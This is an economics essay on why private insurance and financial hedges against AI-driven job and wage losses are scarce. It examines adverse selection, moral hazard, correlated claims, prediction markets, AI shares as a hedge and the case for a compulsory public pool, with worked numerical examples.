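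Waiting periods and job-tenure requirements, the standard defences, don't solve the problem. British insurers typically refuse unemployment claims in the first 90 to 120 days of a policy, according to COVER, a trade magazine. Hendren simulated a six-month wait, and the minimum markup was still 58%. Selling only to people with at least five years in the job raised it to 110% or more. Most of these workers are very unlikely to lose their jobs, so the few who know they are likely to lose theirs raise the price far above what the rest should pay.

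The main weakness for this question is the age of the sample. The Health and Retirement Study covers people over 50 and their spouses, while the employment gap that researchers have linked to AI is among people aged 22 to 25. Hendren found that household heads aged 50 or under cut their food spending by 2.9% before becoming unemployed, so younger workers can also foresee job loss. But nobody has estimated the markup for new entrants to the labour market, who have little work history from which they or an insurer could judge their risk.

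Companies that tried to sell this cover had the same problem. PayCheck Guardian began selling in 2008 and stopped in 2009. An industry consultant said at the time that customers were selecting against the insurer because "they know their situation better than an insurance company might". IncomeAssure topped up state unemployment benefit to half of the old wage, and Hendren estimates that its markup exceeded 500%. According to *What Was Private Unemployment Insurance?*, its contract refunded the premiums but paid no benefit if the layoff was already common knowledge among staff. Customers still seek cover when they are frightened. Kesh Thukaram, a co-founder of Best Insurance, writes in *The return of redundancy cover* that demand jumped before Britain's 2024 election, including among high earners in the City of London who feared what a new government would do.

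### Doubts about adverse selection

Some economists think their profession is too quick to blame missing insurance markets on adverse selection. Bryan Caplan points out in *In Search of Another Theory of Missing Insurance Markets* (Bet On It) that homeowners hardly know more about floods than insurers do, and that in some markets low-risk people buy more insurance. He suspects that many policies are missing because they aren't worth their cost, or because people expect the government to rescue them.

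The evidence on who buys insurance comes from markets that exist. Hendren compares this to looking for lost keys under a lamp-post, because if private knowledge prevents a market from forming, there are no customers to study. Job loss also differs from flooding, since workers hear about their own firm's troubles before outsiders do. Caplan's point about government help is stronger, because the 60% markup is for cover on top of existing state benefits. Hendren considers the case without those benefits, where earlier estimates suggest that workers might pay a markup up to three times as large, which would still be below 300%.

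A market could in principle exist if workers overestimated their risk, because they would then overpay for cover. They would have to overestimate it about 2.5 times, since the insurer needs 430% of the fair price and workers would otherwise pay 175%. Hendren gives a figure of 5.7, but this comes from dividing the 430% by 75%, which is only the amount workers would pay above the fair price. If workers overestimated their risk from AI by about 2.5 times, they could support a market, although most of them would get a bad deal.

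### Does it apply to AI?

A worker who sees a manager testing an AI system on the team's work, or notices that the last two people to leave haven't been replaced, knows something about their own risk of displacement that an insurer doesn't. Best Insurance sets premiums by age and level of benefit, so if AI raises the risk in some occupations, the policy will be a bargain for people in them.

Larger losses, by contrast, make cover easier to sell, because workers will pay a higher markup over the fair price. Hendren studied cover for ordinary unemployment, which lowers food spending by about 9%. If relative risk aversion is 2, a worker would pay a 77% markup for the first unit of cover if consumption would otherwise fall by about 25%, and 336% if it would fall by about 52%. Displaced workers usually lose less than this. On the earlier estimate of how households respond to a permanent loss,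 a 25% fall in income after tax and benefits reduces spending by about 16%, so a worker would pay a markup of only about 42%. But a worker who expects consumption to fall from 100 to 40 would pay a markup of 525% for the first unit.

Adverse selection can therefore explain why no company sells more cover for ordinary job loss, including job loss caused by AI. It explains less well why no company sells cover against a collapse in wages. Workers would want that cover enough to buy it even if a good deal of adverse selection raised premiums, and they know little that insurers don't about how fast AI will advance.

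### Moral hazard

Insured people have less reason to avoid a loss. Suppose the worker whose income has a 10% chance of falling to 40 becomes a little less careful with each unit of cover, so that full cover of 60 raises the chance to 13%. Full cover then costs 7.8 to supply instead of 6.

An insurer could still sell some cover. The first unit costs the insurer just over 0.10, because so little insurance hardly changes anyone's behaviour, and the worker would pay 0.41 for it. The sixtieth unit costs about 0.16, because it also raises the chance of a claim on all the other units, and it is worth only about 0.13 to someone who is already almost fully insured. A sensible insurer would stop somewhere between the two. Hendren credits this argument to Shavell (1979) and concludes that moral hazard limits how much cover people can buy but cannot eliminate the market by itself. It could do so if fixed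 costs were also high enough to exceed the gain from a small policy.

British insurers behave as the argument predicts. A standard redundancy policy covers about 65% of salary, and Which? explains that income protection policies pay less than full salary partly to preserve the incentive to return to work.

The moral hazard arises after a worker is displaced, because insurance can affect how hard they look for a new job and which one they accept, though one worker's policy can't make AI arrive sooner. The problem could be severe for cover against lower pay. If a policy paid the whole difference between the old wage and the new one for 20 years, the worker would lose no income by taking the easiest job available. An insurer could avoid this by basing payments on average pay in the occupation, which no individual controls, but then a worker whose own pay fell further than the average would not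 be fully compensated.

### Losses that arrive together

An insurer needs capital, which is money its owners put at risk so that the company can pay when claims exceed premiums. The owners expect a return on this capital, and customers pay for that return in their premiums.

Suppose each of a million workers has a 1% chance each year that their annual earnings will fall from 100 to 40 for the next 20 years. Discounted at 5% a year, one claim costs 748, so expected claims are about 7.5 per worker per year. Suppose also that investors require a return on their capital 5 percentage points a year higher than it earns in safe assets until it is needed for claims.

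| | Capital per worker | Yearly premium |
|---|---|---|
| Workers lose independently | 0.2 | 7.5 |
| All workers lose in the same year | 705 | 43 |

When workers lose income independently, about 10,000 claim in a typical year, and enough capital for another 300 claims is sufficient in almost every year. When they all lose income together, the company needs the full 748 for every customer, of which 43 comes from premiums. Expected claims are the same in both rows, so the rest of the higher premium pays for capital that goes unused in 99 years out of 100. A worker who bought the policy would live on 57 in every ordinary year to avoid a small chance of living on 40. The company could hold less capital and charge less, but it would then fail in the year when its customers claimed.

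Korinek and Stiglitz also note that premiums for very large events can be high even when the events are unlikely. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* raises a related concern about liability insurance for AI agents, where one failure could produce many claims at once because many businesses rely on the same few companies for their models. Displacement could also produce many claims at once, since a single new model may be able to replace the same work at thousands of firms.

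Hendren argues that correlated losses don't explain why no company insures against ordinary job loss. The year a person was observed accounts for only 0.19% of the variation in who lost a job, so nearly all of the risk was individual. An insurer worried about the shared risk could link its payments to the national unemployment rate and leave that risk with customers.

That is convincing for the years it covers, 1992 to 2013, but it is weak evidence about a technology that did not yet exist. So far the common loss has not appeared in claims for unemployment insurance. California tracks these claims by occupations' exposure to AI, and the California Policy Lab (2026) found no evidence of a surge in AI-related layoffs between the release of ChatGPT and May 2026. But an insurer relying only on that record could underestimate the risk of many workers losing their jobs at once. British insurers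 faced that risk in the pandemic. Thukaram writes that many of them withdrew from the redundancy market because their exposure had risen, so workers lost access to new cover just as the danger became obvious.

Singularity's index could make this worse. Once it passes the agreed level for an occupation, every customer in that occupation who then loses their job can claim. That makes claims easy to check but concentrates them in the periods when AI is doing the most damage.

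If AI causes a hard transition or a lasting collapse in demand for labour, correlated losses are a more serious obstacle than adverse selection. The insurer would struggle to find the money to pay claims, and better information about customers would not help with that. The owners of AI will have the money, and an insurer might try to get some of it by holding shares in their companies.

### Contracts about things nobody has invented

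Arrow's complete markets need a list of every possible state, but as Korinek and Stiglitz point out, nobody can easily write a contract about an invention before it exists. A bookkeeper in 2015 could not have bought cover against large language models, because neither the bookkeeper nor the insurer would have known how to name them in a policy.

Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that a contract could get around this by covering any technological event that lowers wages. The parties would still have to agree on whether technology was the cause, and there may be no correct answer when a firm cuts staff after buying an AI system, losing a customer and facing higher interest rates. The planned eve policy would cover layoffs in which the employer cites AI, which is easy to check. But employers will often cite AI if doing so gives departing employees months of income at no cost to the employer.

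A broader contract could ignore causes and pay whenever the result occurs. For example, the insurance that Hanson proposes on Overcoming Bias could pay out when the share of people in the labour force falls below a set level. Such a contract doesn't have to name the invention, so the difficulty of describing future inventions cannot fully explain the missing market. But the cover costs more because it also includes losses from recessions, trade and anything else that reduces employment, and many of those losses also occur together.

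An insurer must also estimate the probability of the event. Fire insurers can use generations of claims, but there are only a few years of data on AI, and the technology changed too quickly in that time for the statistics to keep up. GovAI expects traditional actuarial models to work poorly for insuring AI agents for the same reason. Insurers that take on a risk they cannot estimate normally charge extra for the uncertainty, which makes workers less likely to accept the price.

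### Sellers who know more than buyers

Adverse selection may matter even for the common part of the risk. An accountant knows no better than an insurer when AI will be able to do an accountant's job, and Korinek and Stiglitz accept this about workers. But they argue that in an ideal market the winners from innovation would insure the losers, and that the winners are almost certainly better informed.

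The usual problem in insurance is that the buyer knows more about the risk than the seller, but here the seller may know more. Suppose an AI company offered to insure accountants at a price that implied a 10% chance of displacement. If the company privately thought the chance was 30%, it would expect to lose money by selling, so accountants might suspect that it sells only when it thinks the chance is lower. If they therefore insist on a lower price, a company that really does believe the chance is 10% may decide not to sell at all. Caplan finds a similar idea unconvincing for flood insurance as long as the insurer has a good reputation. It is more plausible here, because the AI company has seen research that the buyer has not.

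An AI company that sold the cover could also influence whether it had to pay out. If it owed money when employment in accounting fell below some level, it could delay a product or sell it to other industries first. Korinek and Stiglitz worry more that innovators who had insured away all of their returns would have little reason to innovate. In the worker-and-owner example with a 10% chance of AI, owners promise 83 of the 120 that AI would bring them. If that led them to build less, there would be less to share, so full insurance may be infeasible even between people who trust each other completely.

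### Buying too late

Even if none of these obstacles existed and workers could trade with AI owners as freely as in Arrow's theory, the cover would become expensive as AI became more likely. In the earlier example, a worker earned 100 in the ordinary state and 40 in the AI state, an owner earned 100 and 220, and the chance of the AI state was 10%. Suppose that chance were 50% instead.

The price of a unit of consumption in the AI state, measured in units of the ordinary state, is the odds of the AI state multiplied by the same correction for plenty, or (0.5/0.5) × (200/260)² = 0.592. This is nine times the price when the AI state has a 10% probability. The worker's two incomes are worth 100 + 0.592 × 40 = 123.7, out of a total of 200 + 0.592 × 260 = 353.8, so the worker's share falls from 47.3% to about 35%. The worker then consumes about 70 in the ordinary state and 91 in the AI state.

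| Chance of the AI state | Insured worker, ordinary state | Insured worker, AI state | Certain consumption of equal value, insured | The same, uninsured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.5 | 129.3 | 99.7 | 98.5 |
| 10% | 94.5 | 122.9 | 96.8 | 87.0 |
| 50% | 69.9 | 90.9 | 79.0 | 57.1 |
| 90% | 39.5 | 51.4 | 49.9 | 42.6 |

At 50%, insurance is still very valuable because it raises the worker from the equivalent of 57 to 79. But the worker is still 21 worse off than in a world without AI, even though every market in the example works perfectly. A high premium can therefore be an accurate price for a likely loss. Anyone who blames a missing market for a displaced worker's entire loss has to explain why the worker would have bought cover while it was still cheap.

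As Korinek and Stiglitz note, the worker needed insurance against the premium going up. A worker who signed a lasting contract when the chance was 1% would keep 99.5 and 129.3 however likely AI later became. With one-year policies, the worker would pay more each time the forecast got worse. The British policies on sale in 2025 would not have solved this problem even if they had covered lower pay, because their benefits last for a year at most.

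Ordinary job loss has the same problem on a smaller scale. The households that cut their food spending a year or more before unemployment were already suffering from the news that a job was at risk. Hendren suggests that workers may want insurance against getting that news as well as against losing the job.

Hardly anyone could have bought AI cover early enough. Korinek and Stiglitz observe that far-sighted ancestors would have had to buy it for people not yet born, and that by the time anyone could describe AI well enough to insure against it, the chance of it may already have been too high for cheap cover. Someone who starts work in 2030 will face the odds people believe in then, and had no chance to insure earlier at better ones.

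## Checking whether workers can hedge with financial assets

Workers could do without an insurer if they could buy a hedge, which is an asset that pays more when AI lowers their wages. Hedges avoid some of the problems that stop insurance companies from covering this risk, because the seller doesn't need to know anything about the buyer, and the buyer can't cause the payout by searching less hard for a job. If good hedges exist, workers can protect themselves against income losses from AI better than the lack of insurance policies suggests.

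The weakness of a hedge is that it pays on some event other than the worker's own loss. The worker in the first example earns 100, has a 10% chance of earning only 40, and has a relative risk aversion of 2. For the fair premium of 6, this worker buys a contract that pays 60 if some other event with a 10% chance happens, such as a jump in national unemployment.

| Share of the worker's losses in which the contract pays | Certain consumption of equal value |
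|---|---|
| 100% | 94.0 |
| 50% | 88.0 |
| 10% (the two events are unrelated) | 83.6 |
| No contract | 87.0 |

If the contract's payouts are unrelated to the worker's wage losses, buying it leaves the worker worse off than having no cover. It mostly pays when the worker is already doing well, and the worker may lose both the wage and the premium. A contract of this size has to pay out in about 41% of the worker's losses to be worth buying.

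### Markets in incomes

The economist Robert Shiller has long argued for new assets tied to people's incomes. Money and Banking's *Financial Innovation and Risk Management* (2014) describes one tied to national income, the "trill", which Shiller and Mark Kamstra want governments to issue. A trill never matures, and its yearly payment follows the size of the economy. If AI raises output while lowering wages, a trill pays more when wages fall, but not much more. In the earlier worker-and-owner example, output rises by 30% in the AI state while the worker loses 60. To gain 60 from a 30% rise, the worker would need trills that already paid 200 a year, twice the worker's wage.

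Shiller's other version of the contract uses the income of an occupation. Shiller and Schneider (1998), in *Labor Income Indices Designed for Use in Contracts Promoting Income Risk Management*, sorted Americans by job, education and skill into groups that few people moved between, and estimated an index of each group's labour income from 1968 to 1987. The indices varied a lot over time and differed from one another, with farm workers and labourers standing out, so a contract on average national pay would have been a poor hedge for many people.

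Shiller calls cover based on such an index "livelihood insurance". *Toward Livelihood Insurance* argues that it would have made the pandemic much easier to get through. Restaurant workers would have been paid according to how restaurant workers as a group were doing, whereas the government couldn't measure losses accurately and sent money to taxpayers in general.

Money and Banking's *Do US Households Benefit from the Great Moderation* raises the practical objection that an active market would need contracts on a great many occupations, and that new ones keep appearing. AI would make this worse, because an index built on groups that people rarely leave is least reliable when many people are forced to leave them.

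Any index also covers only part of a worker's income risk. Fuster and Willen modelled assets linked to income over a working life and found that the gain from them exceeded 1% of consumption in some cases, but that they removed only a fairly small part of the welfare loss from labour-income risk. Most of that risk has been individual, and an index does not cover individual risk. Livelihood insurance would be worth more if AI devalued whole occupations, because the index would then fall along with each worker's pay.

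### Assets that pay if machines take most jobs

Robin Hanson's plan on Overcoming Bias deals with the extreme case. It first defines an event, such as the share of people in the labour force falling from above 35% to below 10% in under ten years, before a set date. A financial firm then takes a fund of shares, bonds and property from around the world and splits each unit into two securities. The owner of the first gets the unit if the event happens by the date, and the owner of the second gets it if it doesn't. Workers buy the first and investors buy the second.

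Hanson's plan avoids most of the cost of idle capital, which makes it so expensive for an insurer to cover losses that arrive together. The money stays in the fund, investors earn its full return unless the event happens, and nobody can default because the fund already holds whatever it will have to pay. But investors lose everything if the event happens, and if they also live partly on wages, they will want more than the fair price for taking that risk.

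Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1% annual risk would cost about $300 a year, which is the fair price of cover for one year's wages. A permanently displaced worker needs much more, and cover for ten years' wages would cost about $3,000 a year, or a tenth of the wage.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that a payout doesn't protect anyone if mass unemployment changes society for the worse. Hanson replied that the more people have insurance, the less society will suffer. That may be true if tens of millions of people buy it, but one person's purchase makes no difference. That buyer would rely on courts and governments to honour property claims when most voters had no income.

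Much displacement could also happen without triggering Hanson's event. About 62% of American adults are in the labour force. If half of them dropped out, the participation rate would still be about 31%, three times the trigger. People without jobs who are looking for work count as in the labour force, so unemployment could reach 40% without changing the rate. Hanson points out that the workers' security would rise in price as the event became more likely, and that people who lost their jobs early could sell it. This helps those displaced at the start of a collapse, but if AI eliminated a few large occupations and then stopped, the security would expire worthless.

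### Bets on unemployment and layoffs

Contracts close to Arrow's securities already trade in the United States. On Kalshi, a federally regulated prediction market, each contract pays $1 if a stated event happens. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, report that Kalshi has offered contracts on the unemployment rate since 2021 and on monthly job growth since 2023, and that no other liquid financial market exists for either. An earlier market set up by Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank has closed.

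The labour contracts are small. In early March 2026, Kalshi listed $392,404 of trading on how high unemployment would go that year, and its employment page had no contract on any single occupation. A similar contract on Polymarket, a rival platform, had attracted $393,000 from 813 traders (Struct, *How high will US unemployment go in 2026*). Kalshi's total trading in the third quarter was about $142 billion (Gouker, *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings*, 2026). Sports bets and combinations of bets made up about 85% of its volume in the 30 days to 20 November, while finance and economics together made up less than 1% (Chernikova, *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months*, 2026).

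One labour contract pays out if there are more technology layoffs in 2026 than in 2025. Trading in it rose from under $1 million in early March to more than $30 million by 9 April, when Chepkova (2026), in *A Tech Layoff 'Fear Gauge'*, put the market's estimate of the probability at 83%. The trading volume overstates how much protection anyone has, because a contract can change hands many times. By May the contract cost 94.5 cents per dollar of payout, according to Robinhood's *More tech layoffs in 2026 than in 2025*, so a worker who wanted a $60,000 payout would have had to put up $56,700.

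The contract also hedges the wrong event. It pays if the information sector lays off more than 447,000 people in 2026, but a programmer at a bank doesn't work in that sector. The layoff count excludes graduates whom no software firm hires, although most of the effect of AI so far has appeared in lower hiring. The contract also doesn't cover someone who loses a job in 2027, because it will have expired by then.

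In June 2026, traders on one of Kalshi's longer contracts gave a 60% chance that unemployment would pass 8% before 2030, according to Traders Union's *Kalshi traders price higher U.S. unemployment risk*. At that price, $60,000 of cover costs $36,000 in advance. The odds may be unreliable, since Diercks and colleagues warn that contracts on extreme outcomes trade rarely and have stale prices, and workers would most want to insure against those outcomes. Kalshi also caps a trader's stake in one market at $7 million, so a trade union buying the maximum at that price could replace a year's pay of $60,000 for about 194 members.

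Prediction markets can work as hedges for those who find a contract that fits. A broker told Chernikova that every trade the firm had arranged on Kalshi was a genuine hedge, including one by an environmental fund exposed to California's carbon auction. In November 2026 Kalshi also introduced an insurance-like product for consumers, which covers weather and concerts, according to Gouker (2026) in *Kalshi Quietly Enters The Consumer 'Insurance' Business With Kalshi Cover*. Kalshi could presumably list a contract on accountants' pay too, but someone would have to be willing to sell large amounts of it, covering many years ahead.

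### Firms that don't exist yet

Workers who can't insure their income against automation could instead buy shares in the companies that gain from it, but many of those companies may not exist yet. *Displacement risk and asset returns* (Gârleanu, Panageas and Kogan, 2012) presents the standard model of this problem. It began as a working paper, *The Demographics of Innovation and Asset Returns* (2009).

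In the model, new products arrive at random. Each wave raises total output but takes business from existing firms and makes older workers' skills less valuable. Part of the profit from new products goes to existing firms and the rest to entrepreneurs who start new companies.

In Gârleanu and colleagues' model, everyone alive can trade a complete set of Arrow securities but still cannot hedge the risk from innovation. They can insure each other, but a large wave of innovation harms them as a group. The gains go to future entrepreneurs, who cannot sell them insurance because they have not yet entered the economy.

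Suppose all the firms on the stock market are together worth 100. An invention raises the total value of all firms to 150, but new firms account for 70 of that. An investor who owned the whole market beforehand now has 80. This investor has lost a fifth of their savings during a boom, and if they are an older worker, their wage has probably fallen too.

The model distinguishes "growth" firms, which will own some of the future inventions, from "value" firms, which will not. A wave of innovation improves growth firms' prospects and hurts value firms, so growth shares are a partial hedge. Investors will pay more for that protection, so growth shares should earn lower returns on average, as they have historically. To test the model, Gârleanu and colleagues compared American households' spending between 1981 and 2003 with share returns. They found that the spending of different generations moved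 with the gap between returns on value and growth shares. Twenty-three years is a short record for such a test, and it contains no shock like the one people fear from AI.

If large listed companies end up owning most of AI, the model probably understates how well workers can hedge with shares. But even then, shareholders would not get all the gains. Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman (2018) argue in *Left Behind* that part of the gains goes to innovators, who cannot sell claims on ideas they have not had yet.

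The investments workers are most likely to hold are weak hedges. In *Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth* (Gârleanu and Panageas, 2022), more disruption makes the shares of existing firms riskier, which hurts anyone relying on an index fund. Shares in one's own employer may be worse. *Technological Innovation and Labor Income Risk* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2020) uses American administrative records to show that when competing firms innovate, workers' later earnings are lower and large falls are more likely. The employer's shares would probably fall for the same reason. Pay and share prices can also fall together in an ordinary financial crisis. Employers normally protect their staff from some of the firm's bad luck, but *Risk Premia, Limited Firm Insurance, and Heterogeneous Earnings Risk* (Meeuwis, Papanikolaou and Schmidt, 2026) finds that they do so less when financial conditions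 worsen, especially for lower-paid workers.

### AI shares as a partial hedge

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) applies this idea to AI. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the preface and supplied an outline and a set of tests. AI agents then wrote nearly all the rest, including the model and the proofs, and Chen corrected a few errors by hand.

In the paper's model, each year carries a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI that displaces people's income. Total consumption rises by 50%, but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less. The rest goes to AI owners, whose founder stakes and other private shares the household cannot buy.

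The household can buy two kinds of listed shares. AI companies pay 15% of all dividends before the singularity and 32% afterwards. Total dividends also rise by 50%, so AI companies' dividends rise 3.2-fold, while other companies' dividends rise only 1.2-fold. AI shares therefore pay most after the singularity, when the household is poorest. At the paper's risk aversion of 4, an extra unit of consumption is worth about 3.2 times as much to the household then as before the singularity.

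Investors who want this protection push up the share price. The usual measure is the price-dividend ratio, the price of a share divided by its yearly dividend.

| Chance of a singularity each year | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |

At 1%, AI shares cost twice as much for each dollar of dividends. Almost all of that premium comes from the demand for a hedge. Under the same equations, AI shares would cost only about 4% more if the household could protect itself fully by buying the private shares. The premium is also smaller if some singularities would cause human extinction, because no one would be alive to receive the dividends.

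Real AI shares are expensive too, but this is weak evidence that people hold them as insurance, because investors may simply expect high profits. According to the paper, part of the Nasdaq index's lead over the wider market since 2015 reflects higher earnings.

The hedge is also costly in the model. At a 1% risk, AI shares yield 3.8% a year in dividends and other shares yield 7.5%, so a household with $300,000 in AI shares gives up about $11,000 a year unless and until the event happens.

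### How many shares a worker would need

Suppose a worker who earns $60,000 a year wants to replace that wage for ten years, and expects AI shares to triple in value if AI takes their job.

1. Ten years' pay is $600,000, before discounting.
2. Each dollar of shares becomes three dollars, a gain of two.
3. The worker therefore needs $300,000 of shares, or five years' pay.

Selling everything, including the original stake, would reduce this to $200,000. But the worker presumably saved that stake for something else, such as retirement, and anyone can spend their savings without a hedge. Discounting at 5% a year lowers the $300,000 to about $230,000.

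The answer depends heavily on how much the price of AI shares rises. Solving the equations in Chen's model shows that the price rises to about 2.35 times its earlier level when the shares' dividends triple. The price rises less than dividends because investors expect less further growth once AI companies make up a third of the market.

| What the worker owns | Price after the event, compared with before | Holding needed for a gain of $600,000 |
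|---|---|---|
| Shares that triple | 3 | $300,000 |
| AI shares in Chen's model | 2.35 | $444,000 |
| The whole market in Chen's model | 1.5 | $1,200,000 |
| Other shares in Chen's model | 1.2 | $3,000,000 |

Few households have anything like this. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances, 58% of American families owned shares, including through funds and retirement accounts, and the median holding among those families was about $52,000. Roughly seven families in ten therefore had less than $52,000 in shares or none. Even if the median holding had doubled since then and were all in AI companies, it would be about a third of what the worker needs.

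Families with more than $300,000 in shares can hedge to some extent, but they are also the best able to withstand a fall in pay. Employment in exposed jobs has fallen furthest among 22- to 25-year-olds, who have had hardly any time to save. They could not safely borrow to buy the shares either, because if AI disappointed, the shares would fall and they would still owe the money. Unless a public fund gave everyone shares, most workers could not hedge their risk by investing, even if they chose exactly the right companies.

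### When people who cannot hedge prefer to block AI

People who can't protect themselves from a technology may prefer that nobody builds it. Chen's paper extends the model to show how this could happen even when AI would produce enough for the winners to compensate the losers.

The household now starts with 70% of all consumption. A singularity has a 70% chance of being good, which more than doubles the household's consumption, and a 30% chance of being bad, which cuts it by 25%. The household can instead block AI permanently by giving up 1% of its consumption every year. In the paper's numerical example, with a 1% annual chance of a singularity and a risk aversion of 10, the household blocks AI. If it could buy the private shares, its consumption would rise by half after either kind of singularity, and it would let AI go ahead.

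Chen warns in the preface that the paper's general result is incorrect as stated and holds only if there is no extinction risk. The paper assigns extinction a utility of zero and every level of consumption a negative utility, so the household would prefer extinction to being alive.

Without extinction risk, the same equations imply that the household in the numerical example blocks AI only if its risk aversion is about 9 or more, which is higher than any of the corrected averages discussed earlier. At a risk aversion of 4, the household would accept the gamble.

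This is an average household, though, and it loses only 25% in the bad case. A worker who lives entirely on wages could lose much more. A person with a risk aversion of 4 whose consumption would fall by 60% in the bad case, like that of the worker who drops from 100 to 40, would choose to block AI, despite a 70% chance that a singularity would more than double their consumption.

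## Testing whether a government can do better than the market

If workers can neither buy insurance against AI nor build it from shares, they bear a risk they would pay to get rid of. This missing market doesn't by itself justify a government scheme, because whatever stopped private insurers may stop a government too, and a public scheme can cost more than the loss it removes.

### The same obstacles for both sides

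Economists had this argument about foreign trade long before AI. People who make goods that compete with imports can lose their livelihoods when foreign prices fall, and nobody sells insurance against that either. Eaton and Grossman argued in *Tariffs as Insurance* that free trade is therefore not the best policy for a small country facing uncertain world prices if some workers and machines can't change industry. A tariff could partly replace the missing insurance by keeping up the domestic price of what these people make, so that consumers in effect compensate them.

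Avinash Dixit objected that this argument assumed private insurance was missing without explaining why. A model that omits the cause can't show whether public insurance might fail for the same reason. Dixit therefore modelled moral hazard in *Trade and insurance with moral hazard* (1987) and adverse selection in *Trade and Insurance with Adverse Selection* (1989). The country in the 1989 paper has a safe sector and a risky one. People differ in their chance of succeeding in the risky sector, and only they know their own chance. If the government knows no more than the insurers, the best policy includes no tariffs. And if the competitive market reaches an equilibrium, no policy under the same limits can help one person without hurting another.

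Dewit (1996), in *Export Insurance Subsidisation and Undistorted Trade Creation*, describes Dixit's test as one of "fair comparison" and applies it to insurance for exporters whose foreign customers may not pay. Dewit concludes that a public insurer that knows no more than its private rivals can still do better, under certain conditions, by subsidising premiums, because it can draw on taxes while private insurers have to break even. Most of the rich countries in Dewit's figures subsidised their export insurance this way between 1988 and 1992, typically at a cost of around 5% of the exports they insured.

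A tariff can be justified again if the government has a different goal. *Distributing the Gains from Trade With Incomplete Information* supposes that a government must make sure nobody loses from trade but doesn't know how much each person would lose. A tariff is then one of the best tools, because it protects people without the government having to identify them.

Dixit showed that anyone who proposes public cover has to identify what prevents private insurance, apply the same obstacle to the government, and only then compare the government with the market. This does not prove that governments should stay out. For AI, the obstacles are workers' private knowledge of their own risk, the effect of cover on their effort, losses that hit many workers at once, and inventions that nobody could describe in advance.

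### Wages as a substitute for insurance

Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986) argue in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* that when information is imperfect or markets are incomplete, there is almost always some tax or subsidy that could make everybody better off. In *Existence, Regularity, and Constrained Suboptimality of Competitive Allocations*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that in economies with several goods and too few assets, even a planner who can use only the existing assets can almost always improve on the market by changing what people hold, which changes the prices they later face. Economists call this constrained inefficiency, meaning that a government could improve the outcome without creating the missing markets.

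The worker and the owner from the first section each have 100 in the ordinary state. In the AI state, which has a 10% chance, the worker has 40 and the owner has 220. The worker would give up as much as 0.69 units in the ordinary state to get one more unit in the AI state. The owner would accept as little as 0.023 units in the ordinary state in exchange for giving up one unit in the AI state.

Suppose a policy raises wages by 1 in the AI state and lowers them by 0.1 in the ordinary state. The wages are paid by the owner, who loses 1 in the AI state and gains 0.1 in the ordinary state. The worker and the owner both prefer this to what they had, even though nobody has sold any insurance. No single firm or worker could make this change, because each is too small to affect wages. With complete markets, both would already value a unit in the AI state at about 0.066 units in the ordinary state,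 so any wage change that helped one would hurt the other.

Greenwald and Stiglitz's general formula works in the same way. When a small policy change alters a price, the total gain is

−Σₖ pₖ Δsₖ (Σₕ λₕₖ zₕₖ).

Here pₖ is the probability of state k, Δsₖ is the change in the price in that state, and zₕₖ is the amount household h buys, which is negative if it sells. λₕₖ is how much household h values extra money in state k compared with money today. Every purchase is someone else's sale, so the amounts zₕₖ add up to zero. If all households valued money equally in each state, the sum in brackets would also be zero, and the price change would only transfer money between households. When markets are incomplete, households value money differently, and the sum is zero only by coincidence.

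The formula doesn't tell a government what to do. Lee and Zeckhauser show this with two small examples in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete* (1982). In each, two groups make different goods and must divide their resources between two equally likely futures before they know which will happen.

In one example with two groups and two possible futures, each group is twice as productive in one future as in the other, and the groups' good futures differ. Without intervention, each group puts about 56% of its resources into its own good future. If both put in 60%, everyone would gain the equivalent of about 0.25% of consumption, because in each future the group doing well would produce more, which would lower the price of its product for the group doing badly. In the other example, only the productivity figures are different, but everyone would gain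 by taking less risk instead of more. A government that knew the theorem but not the figures might therefore encourage risk-taking when it should discourage it, or the reverse.

Lee and Zeckhauser also point out that the argument fails when people are "all in the same boat". A change in prices can't move money from those who have plenty to those who are short if everyone is short at the same time. The argument therefore applies between workers and AI owners, and perhaps between exposed and unexposed occupations, but not among workers who all face the same fall in pay.

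Greenwald and Stiglitz concede that their simple policy prescriptions no longer hold when an economy has several distortions at once, as every real economy does. They also set aside the politics of passing a good tax. Their result refutes the claim that a market without insurance must already be doing as well as it can. A government may therefore be able to improve on the market in specific cases, possibly including excessive automation, but each case needs its own evidence.

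Their result on moral hazard is easier to apply. Each insured person's carelessness raises everyone's premium. The government can't observe care any better than an insurer can, but it can subsidise fire extinguishers and tax alcohol. For job loss, the equivalent might be subsidies for training or for the costs of looking for work. This passes Dixit's test because the government's advantage comes from its power to tax, not from better information. The advantage would disappear if insurers could base premiums on everything their customers buy.

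### A compulsory pool

A government can deal directly with adverse selection by making safe workers join, which no insurer can do. In the two-group example, safe workers had a 2% chance of their income falling from 100 to 40, and risky workers had a 20% chance. The safe workers refused full cover, which left the risky workers paying 12 instead of 6.6. If the law makes everyone join, the premium stays at 6.6 and everyone consumes 93.4, whether or not their income falls.

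Insurers could do a little better than in that example by offering two policies. Suppose they sell full cover for 12, and also a small policy that pays 20 and costs 0.4, which is the fair price for a safe worker. Risky workers still prefer full cover, so only safe workers buy the small policy, and it breaks even. This works only if insurers can stop customers from buying several small policies.

| Certain consumption of equal value | Safe worker | Risky worker | Someone who doesn't yet know their group |
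|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 97.1 | 76.9 | 85.8 |
| Market with full cover only | 97.1 | 88.0 | 92.3 |
| Market with two policies | 98.3 | 88.0 | 92.9 |
| Compulsory pool | 93.4 | 93.4 | 93.4 |

The pool is the best of the four arrangements for a worker who doesn't yet know whether they are safe or risky. Once workers know, the pool leaves a safe worker 3.7 worse off than the simpler market does and 4.9 worse off than the two-policy market does, while a risky worker gains 5.4.

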